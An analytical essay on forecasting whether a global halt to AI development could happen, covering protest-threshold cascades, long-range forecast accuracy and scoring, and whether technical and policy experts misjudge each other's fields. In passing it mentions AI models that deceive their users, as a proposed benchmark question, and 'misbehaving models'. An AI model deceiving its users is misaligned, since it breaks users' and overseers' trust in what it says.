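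Suppose ten people are deciding whether to join a protest, and each will join once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 goes out alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one protester and joins, which makes two, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins as well. This continues until all ten have joined.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still goes out, but nobody else is willing to act after seeing a single protester, so the protest ends with one participant. The average threshold has only risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and a poll of how strongly people felt would find the two groups almost identical. Yet a journalist would probably describe the first group as in revolt and the second as content apart from one dissenter.

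Pollsters could in principle ask people how many others would have to protest before they joined in, but few people know this about themselves, and an error in a single answer could reverse the forecast. National polls also don't record who sees whom, which matters because the same protester could start a movement in one town and fail in another where all the neighbours are cautious.

Granovetter's example depends on people following their thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in behaviour can make the outcome easier to predict. In the stalled group of ten, suppose that each of the nine people at home has a 5% chance each week of going out on impulse. One such person is enough to restart the process, because two protesters bring out both people with a threshold of 2, and everyone else follows. The chance that at least one of the nine goes out on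 impulse is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, in any given week and 99% within ten weeks. Both groups now almost certainly end up with everyone protesting, but to answer a question with a deadline, a forecaster must still predict when this will happen.

### Employees who doubt their companies

In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others said training should stop. Private doubt among employees whose companies keep building is the kind of gap between private and public preferences that Kuran describes. If some of these employees keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs or their colleagues' respect, a few prominent resignations could lead many others to speak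 out.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether this is so. The report doesn't establish how many employees share the doubts, let alone how many would refuse to work or how many others would have to refuse first. A poll showing that employees wanted a stop wouldn't reveal those thresholds either, as in the group of ten. Even a successful revolt at both companies would pause only those two companies. A global AI halt depends most on the thresholds of political leaders in Washington and Beijing, each of whom may be willing to stop only if the other does.

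Companies' public positions can change quickly. In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Their endorsements look like a cascade, in which each was willing to speak once a rival had, but with only four companies, a few phone calls beforehand would explain them equally well.

### The breaks that never came

Most predicted political upheavals never happen, but a forecaster impressed by the revolutions of 1989 can easily start to expect them everywhere. Tetlock's forecasters judged 40 border cases that he had chosen because trouble seemed possible, and 31 were unchanged after 25 years. Quebec, Scotland and Iraqi Kurdistan all held votes on independence, and none became an independent state. In 1997 the generalists gave, on average, a 13% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years and an 18% chance within 25, and nobody did in either period.

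Even an excellent analyst would raise mostly false alarms, because sudden political upheavals are so rare. Suppose that 2% of governments fall in such an upheaval each year, and that the analyst foresees nine in ten of these cases but also raises a false alarm about one in ten of the other governments. Among 1,000 governments in one year, the analyst would correctly foresee 18 of the 20 upheavals and wrongly predict 98 others. Fewer than one alarm in six would be right, though someone who remembered only the successes would think the analyst much more accurate.

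Kuran's theory has a related weakness as a forecasting tool, since it can explain a regime's fall by hidden discontent and its survival by thresholds that were too high. Kuran did propose a measure of "revolutionary potential", which is the shift in public support that a revolution would bring minus the jump in expected support needed to start it, both as shares of the largest possible shift. If a 20-point jump would raise public support for the opposition from zero to 100%, the potential is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. If a 50-point jump would raise it from zero to only 80%, the potential is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. Calculating this for a real country requires knowing the private preferences that its people are concealing.

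Kuran didn't claim he could name the next country to fall. His 1989 paper cites the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that even a hopelessly inefficient government can usually hold on to power if its elite stays united, with Albania and North Korea as the examples. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, while North Korea's ruling family still rules. Tullock's observation may be correct, but a reader in 1989 couldn't have used it to predict which of the two governments would fall without knowing which elite would split.

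The fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 and the Arab uprisings of 2011 came as surprises, which is a reason not to put the chance of a halt at one in a thousand merely because no government sponsors a treaty today. These cases don't justify putting it at 30%, though, because many other improbable events could happen just as suddenly, and almost all of them won't.

### Distance, and events that happen once

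Forecasts of slow-moving political change get worse the further ahead they look, but they don't become worthless at any fixed point. In Tetlock's long-range results, the average error on border questions rises from 0.06 at five years to 0.15 at 25. Part of this increase arises because more borders change over 25 years, which makes the outcomes more uncertain. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate allows for that. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years, but only about a tenth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years.

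Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to these errors and extended them. On border changes, after a little more than 50 years, both groups would do no better than someone who always answers 50%, while the nuclear specialists would still be ahead after 100 years. Each curve is based on three horizons and one period of history, so these projections are guesses.

Forecasters also raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If a risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies 19% over ten and 41% over 25. People who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly gave lower figures for longer periods than a constant risk would imply, although nuclear specialists came closest. Someone who gives a halt a 5% chance by 2030 and a 7% chance by 2050 may have a reason to think the opportunity will soon pass. Otherwise, they probably just adjusted the first number slightly to get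 the second.

There is little evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts because few old forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that many were too vague to judge or depended on information that is no longer available. The precise ones often concern steady trends, such as a 1980 forecast that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was only a few per cent too high. That accuracy does not show that the same forecaster would have foreseen the end of the Soviet Union.

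People become good at forecasting by making many forecasts and quickly finding out which were wrong. Nobody can practice this way on a global halt to AI development. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-term questions and views of long-term dangers. The forecasters who had been most accurate by 2025 were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than the least accurate, so their records don't show which group to believe.

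One rare event can also reverse a ranking. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, compared with the generalists' 13%. No nuclear war occurred, and the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists' average error over the 10- and 25-year forecasts rose to 0.85, and the generalists' to 0.73. The specialists may well have understood the danger better, but their score depended on whether a single event happened.

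The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities, even when they differ tenfold. If a halt occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998. Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The first forecaster would score 4.6, the second 6.9, and anyone who had said zero would score infinity.

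Until a halt occurs, every scoring rule gives the best score to whoever assigned it the lowest probability. Always predicting no change beat the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and for a halt this means forecasting 0% every year. That forecast would have a perfect record so far, and a forecaster with good reasons for saying 0.1% would have scored almost as well.

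## Whether technical and policy experts misjudge each other's field

Track records can't yet show whose estimate of the probability of a global AI halt to trust, so people tend to defer to experts. But comparing a halt with alignment research takes two kinds of expertise that few people combine. Machine learning researchers know why alignment is hard, and specialists in diplomacy know why it is hard to get two rival powers to accept inspections. A common suspicion is that each group overlooks the obstacles in the other's field and so thinks the other has the easier job.

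A testable version of this hypothesis has two parts. The first is that technical researchers think a halt is more likely than policy experts do, and policy experts think alignment is more likely to succeed than technical researchers do. The second is that the outsiders are too optimistic in both cases. Evidence for the first part would not establish the second, because the outsiders might be right.

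### An invented disagreement

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technical researcher gives alignment a 10% chance of success and a halt a 20% chance, while a policy expert gives alignment 40% and a halt 5%. Each would rather fund work in the other's field.

| Whose estimates an observer uses | Alignment | Halt | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technical researcher's | 10% | 20% | 28% |
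| The policy expert's | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Each person's for their own field | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Each person's for the other's field | 40% | 20% | 52% |
| Each person's for their own field, with the halt tripled | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |

*An invented example. The last column treats the two successes as independent.*

An observer who trusts each expert only on their own field gives alignment a 10% chance of success and a halt 5%, and so favours alignment. Trusting each expert only on the other's field gives 40% and 20%, which is the same ranking, because in this example both overrate the other's field fourfold. If the hypothesis is true, it therefore mainly affects how worried the observer should be. The chance that at least one project succeeds is 52% on the outsiders' figures and 14.5% on the insiders'.

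The ranking depends more on whether the experts judge their own fields correctly. If policy experts underrate the chance of sudden political breaks threefold, the chance of a halt is 15% and the order reverses. A twofold error would make the two outcomes equally likely. Technical researchers may also be too pessimistic about alignment, in which case a halt is more likely only if the policy experts' error is more than twice as large as the technical researchers'. If both groups underrate their own field threefold, the chance is 30% for alignment and 15% for a halt.

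The ranking of the two chances matters less to a donor than which one is cheaper to raise, and neither person in the example has estimated that.

### Rival explanations

People may underrate obstacles outside their field, but there are at least three competing hypotheses, and two of the four predict the same survey answers.

| Explanation | Technical researchers' estimate for a halt, compared with policy experts' | Policy experts' estimate for alignment, compared with technical researchers' | Who is closer to the truth |
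|---|---|---|---|
| People overlook the obstacles in other fields | Higher | Higher | Insiders |
| Specialists are too gloomy about their own field | Higher | Higher | Outsiders |
| Technical researchers dismiss politics as hopeless | Lower | No prediction | Policy experts |
| Specialists overrate the work they have invested in | Lower | Lower | Outsiders |

*What each explanation predicts.*

Policy specialists could easily underestimate the chance of a halt. Someone who has spent thirty years on arms control has seen dozens of proposals fail and will expect the next one to fail too. That expectation is usually right, but it is wrong when the obstacles suddenly disappear, as they did in Germany in 1989.

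Experts' investment in their own field has the opposite effect, biasing them toward optimism about it. People choose careers in projects they think can succeed, and then depend on those projects for money and reputation. A poll of alignment researchers therefore reaches few of the people who decided early on that alignment was impossible.

People also leave fields, which complicates any comparison. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research, then announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communications first because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Technical people can make this move without being optimistic about politics, since someone who gives alignment a 1% chance and a halt a 5% chance can reasonably campaign for the halt. What people work on shows how they rank the two projects, but not whether their probabilities are too high, which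 is what the hypothesis is about.

### Research on overreach

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a remedy for many illnesses. Ballantyne points out that many important questions need evidence from several fields, so trespassing on them is hard to avoid, and he recommends lower confidence and more collaboration. Whether a halt would come in time is such a question because it involves both computer science and politics, so engineers and diplomats who answer it are both judging matters outside their field.

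Ballantyne's argument gives a reason to expect outsiders to make errors, but not in one particular direction. They could be too pessimistic about the neighbouring field as easily as too optimistic.

Two psychological studies cited on this question are about something slightly different. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with a list of financial terms, some of them invented. People who considered themselves knowledgeable were more likely to claim familiarity with the invented terms, even after a warning that some terms did not exist. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed to know more places that didn't exist.

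In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, before and after writing the explanations. More educated people judged themselves fairly accurately on general topics but overestimated how well they could explain topics close to their college major, apparently because they didn't notice how much they had forgotten.

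Both studies found that people were overconfident in the field they thought they knew. This is a problem for anyone who tries to correct for experts' misjudgments of other fields by trusting each expert within their own. If a policy expert's 5% estimate for a halt rests on a half-remembered account of why the Baruch Plan failed, it deserves less weight than the expert's title suggests. However, neither study asked anyone to forecast, and people who can't explain a subject in detail may still have good instincts about it. Tetlock's early work is more relevant, since it found that political experts struggled to forecast politics better than experts from other fields did.

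### Forecasts by profession

The largest direct comparison of professions comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Murphy and colleagues compared its computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists on 14 questions about AI progress and adoption. The questions asked for several dates and percentiles, which gave 68 forecasts to compare for each of the six pairs of professions, or 408 comparisons in total.

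Only 32 of the comparisons between professions, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the professions largely predict similar futures, and that the wide disagreement among experts has little to do with their field. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

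Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their professional groups are small. With 119 policy specialists and 76 computer scientists, their test would reliably detect a difference only if a randomly chosen member of one group gave a higher forecast than a randomly chosen member of the other at least about 62% of the time. The test could therefore miss a modest tendency among policy specialists to expect faster progress.

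Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found much the same on economic questions. They surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, which fits poorly with the stereotype that engineers expect explosive growth and economists don't. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them.

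They also asked for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, along with the probability of each scenario, so they could tell whether two people disagreed about the technology or about its consequences. Most of the long-run disagreement was about the consequences. A study of halts could similarly ask for the chance that alignment goes badly, and for the chance of a halt if it does and if it goes well. Two people who both put the overall chance of a halt at 10% might give different answers to all three questions.

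LEAP's 14 questions covered subjects such as mathematics benchmarks, robotaxis, drug discovery and AI companions, and none concerned alignment, a treaty or a halt. So the comparison shows that policy specialists who follow AI closely make similar forecasts to computer scientists about its capabilities and uses. It doesn't show whether the two groups would also agree about alignment or a halt. To find that out, a study would have to ask both groups the alignment question and the halt question, which neither LEAP's published comparison by profession nor the economic survey did.

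LEAP's one result about genuine outsiders runs against the hypothesis. The American public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in only 21%. The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. Superforecasters, who are mostly generalists, also tended to predict less progress where they differed from the experts. If outsiders generally overlooked obstacles, they should have predicted more progress than the experts. Instead, they seem to expect the world to stay closer to how it is now. If the same habit carries over to politics, technical researchers would tend to underestimate the probability of a halt.

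This may not carry over to alignment, because "how things are now" is ambiguous there. A diplomat who assumes that engineers generally fix their products will be optimistic about alignment without having thought about it, while one who has read about misbehaving models will not be optimistic.

### How well insiders know the technical field

Relying on experts for forecasts in their own field assumes that those forecasts are good. On AI capabilities, their record since 2022 is poor. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists did better than superforecasters on AI progress but still gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 25%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later underestimate. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard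 part of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and one or two lucky answers would noticeably change the score.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected this to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey was still open on 8 May when the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert had also given only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI helped to prove one, the Riemann hypothesis,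 in November 2026.

In all of these misses, progress was faster than forecast, and people from every profession on the panel made the same error. The misses don't show whether technical researchers are too pessimistic or too optimistic about alignment. Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for alignment research, so their 10% could be too high. But AI systems that can prove famous theorems might also do alignment research well, which would make the 10% too low.

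Questions about catastrophe don't isolate experts' views on alignment either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in LEAP's ninth wave gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Someone who gives alignment a 90% chance of success and expects no halt would answer about 10%. Someone who gives alignment a 60% chance and a timely halt 75% would give the same answer, since 0.4 × 0.25 is also 10%, even though the first person is confident in engineers and the second in governments. The published summary of that wave doesn't split the answers by profession.

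### Technical people on politics

The charge that technical people dismiss politics too quickly comes from their own circle. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had given little serious thought to slowing it down. She parodied a conversation in which people spend over a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, give up, and then reject the idea of not building the dangerous machine because it would require coordinating too many people. She objected that her friends would attempt absurdly ambitious engineering but expected any political plan to look feasible from the start.

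If Grace is right, technical people underestimated the chance of a halt in 2022, which is the opposite of what the cross-field hypothesis predicts. But her evidence was mostly conversations among people she knew, and she was trying to persuade her readers. Opinion has also changed since then. According to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for the tools needed to pace the automation of AI research deliberately. Their signatures show that they want the option, but not how likely they think a halt is.

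MIRI's treaty drafts offer a more concrete check because they show what technically minded people expect governments to accept. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to review any real treaty.

Some of the draft treaty's provisions look like the work of people who haven't negotiated with a great power. It would create an executive council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, with one vote each. A majority could order a short-notice inspection, so the United States and China could both vote against inspecting an American data centre and lose. Both countries have a veto in the Security Council and have shown no wish to give it up. The draft would also give each state 120 days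 after the treaty takes effect to find every sizeable cluster of AI chips on its territory and move it to a monitored site. According to a footnote in the draft, the START nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published later in 2025 starts with only the United States and China on the executive council, deciding by consensus. Whatever prompted this change, a diplomat would have advised moving in the same direction. It looks as if a technical group learned about another field's obstacles by working on them, which suggests that how long someone has worked on a question matters more than what they studied. The drafters also asked for reviewers, which counts in their favour because it suggests they didn't think treaty-writing was easy. However, being good at drafting treaties doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and neither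 text gives a probability that governments would sign.

Campaigners who have met politicians report that ignorance is a bigger obstacle than hostility. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote in 2025 that very few of the more than 70 British parliamentarians she had briefed were up to date on the risks of AI. By the end of that year, more than 100 had backed the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. This is some evidence that policy experts who expected no support from parliament were too pessimistic.

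But legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, and backing a statement carries almost no risk for them. A British parliamentarian also can't stop training runs in California or Hangzhou. The briefings are decent evidence that politicians can quickly change their minds about whether a danger exists, which is roughly what Guest meant by a risk awareness moment, but they are little evidence of what Washington would give up.

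### Policy experts on both fields

Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about their own field. In the survey that CFR ran from April to June 2026, more than 80% of respondents expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. The median score was 29 on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. This score is not a probability, but the same respondents seem very unlikely to give a verified global halt a 50% chance.

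The respondents were less pessimistic about the effect of a shock. More than 70% thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have minimal effect. Brandt and Segal write that 70% named an accident as the most likely trigger for change, which slightly overstates the result, because respondents judged the effect of each event separately. Their pessimism was about the present course, so an expert could consistently expect fragmented rules and also think that a disaster would make strict ones possible.

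The CFR survey also comes closest to testing half the hypothesis. Of the 232 respondents who named their profession, 28% (about 65 people) worked in international relations or security and 17% (about 39) in AI or computer science research. Both groups answered the same political question. CFR published answers by age, showing that respondents over 65 were far less likely than younger ones to expect AI capabilities to stay concentrated, but it did not publish them by field. A breakdown by field could show whether the AI and computer science researchers were more hopeful about governance than the international relations and security respondents, but with about 39 people in one group, it would reveal only a large difference.

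Respondents also rated their own knowledge on a scale from one to five, and 73% gave themselves a four or five for international relations, compared with 39% for technical developments in AI. This suggests that many of them recognize the limits of their technical knowledge, which experts who make judgments outside their field typically do not. However, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning's results give reason to doubt whether the 39% know as much as they think.

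There is little evidence on how hard policy experts think alignment is, and what exists doesn't fit the optimistic 40% in the invented example. Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the companies' call for a slower pace by saying that safety measures keep failing while internal incidents pile up. His colleague Scott Singer called the science of verification nascent and said it was not yet clear what was technically possible. Neither sounds like an outsider who assumes that engineers have the problem under control. But both were describing the present, and someone could accept both remarks and still think researchers will eventually succeed.

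Other policy specialists doubt that the problem deserves priority. Brookings' podcast episode *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) asks whether existential fears are overshadowing more immediate threats. A specialist who thinks they are might give alignment a high chance of success because superintelligence seems remote, not because the research seems easy. To separate these reasons, a survey would need to ask for the chance that alignment succeeds if developers build superintelligence.

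Classifying people as technical or policy experts is also difficult. Elham Tabassi, one of the Brookings guests, is an engineer who used to lead AI work at the US standards agency, and Leicht and Singer follow the AI laboratories closely for a living. Journalists call people like these AI policy experts. The hypothesis that policy experts misjudge the technical field is more plausible for an ambassador or a senator's chief of staff, but there is little reason to collect their views on alignment.

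### The assessments of September 2026

When the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026, foreign policy analysts had to judge the prospects within days. Their judgments can now be compared with twelve weeks of events.

Leicht thought the companies had to agree on a standard for what counted as "paced" development, find a way to check compliance, and win over the government. He noted that President Trump had shown no interest and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Singer reported that China's foreign ministry had dismissed the calls as fearmongering, but thought its position might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

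Leicht's list has held up well. The companies had begun discussing a standard but did not yet have one. OpenAI's leaders suggested defining their proposed limits on AI by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. Checking moved faster. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged for some embedded outside evaluators, which Leicht had called the most obvious mechanism. The government did little beyond Trump's vague "joint guardrails".

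Singer's guess about China is harder to judge. Xi's call for human control of AI at the Shenzhen summit sounds softer than "fearmongering", but Chinese officials have used such language for years, and nothing public suggests that Chinese companies had found the kind of evidence Singer had in mind. His earlier essay held up better. In May, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that talks could succeed this time although previous ones had failed, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Singer, a specialist, had revised his view of what was possible before events supported it. This is weak evidence against the idea that policy experts miss political openings.

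The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, observed in September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had begun a formal pause. It warned that key groups might not engage with pacing until the American or Chinese government treated it as at least a possibility. Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks while Trump was still sceptical of regulation, so at least one company acted before the governments did. But a six-week delay by a single developer falls far short of coordinated pacing, and the warning may still be right about that.

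The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that readers shouldn't count them out either. This is sensible advice, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it is consistent with "joint guardrails", a signed treaty or a breakdown of talks. In a companion Atlantic Council article, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), experts assessed the diplomacy, the state of the technology and the risk to the human race, which is a lot for any group of specialists to cover in two days.

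GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (November 2026) features an interview with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. He thinks stronger regulation is urgent but that the race with China makes slowing down harder. Buchanan saw this obstacle from inside government and still wants stricter policy, so indifference can't explain his pessimism.

Overall, the analysts described the obstacles accurately, and Leicht's claims were specific enough to check. Their record provides almost no evidence about whether policy experts underestimate the chance of a halt, because even someone who puts that chance at 20% by the end of 2035 would hardly expect a halt in any particular twelve weeks.

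### A test

To settle this question, a study would need to have technical and policy experts forecast short-term events in both fields. It should score each group separately on each field, because an overall score could hide that engineers forecast AI developments well but Congress badly.

Accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because the hypothesis concerns the direction of the errors. The organisers could write every question so that Yes means that a field's project moved forward. Examples might be a second meeting of the US–China incident channel by a given date, or a new model that deceives its users half as often as its predecessor on a fixed test. For each group and field they would then calculate

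bias = average forecast − share of events that happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that technical researchers give 64 political steps an average probability of 30% and policy experts give them 15%. If 10 of the steps happen (16%), the researchers' average was 14 points too high and the policy experts' was about 1 point too low, so the researchers were overlooking obstacles. If 19 happen (30%), the researchers were right and the policy experts' average was 15 points too low. A survey can measure the 15-point gap between the groups today, but we can't tell which group was wrong until the outcomes are known.

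With 64 independent questions, luck would typically move the share of Yes outcomes by about five points, so a 15-point bias would be noticeable but a five-point bias would not. Political questions are rarely independent, since one failed summit can turn ten of them to No, so organisers would want more than 64 questions, spread over many countries and subjects.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) offers a partial model for comparing technical and policy experts. It compares experts' probabilities with those of the Metaculus community and of AI systems built by three forecasting companies, and tracks which questions have resolved. Adding AI forecasters would give technical and policy experts a common standard that comes from neither field. But expert forecasts were available for only six main events, far too few to detect a bias.

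Either side could rig the result through its choice of questions. Tetlock and colleagues propose adversarial collaborations, in which rival schools negotiate bets on the issues that divide them and use scorecards that reward people for honouring the bets. Here, each group could write half the questions for each field and reject any it considered loaded. Organisers should also replace the labels "technical" and "policy" with the number of years each person has worked in each field, because people like Tabassi would otherwise be placed in whichever group needed members.

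Alignment questions would be the hardest to get right, because alignment is harder to measure than capabilities. Question writers would be tempted to ask about benchmarks instead, where LEAP has already found little difference between the professions. Laboratories also publish more results when a safety method works than when it fails, which would make optimists about alignment look more accurate than they are.

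A year of questions about Washington and Beijing will probably include no sudden political break, in which case the policy experts who gave such breaks the lowest probabilities will score best. Organisers could instead ask about sudden changes across the world's roughly 200 governments. If 2% of governments fell unexpectedly each year, there would be about four cases a year. Within a decade, the study could show whether specialists tend to give such events a third of the probability they deserve, because chance would typically move the total of 40 by only about six.
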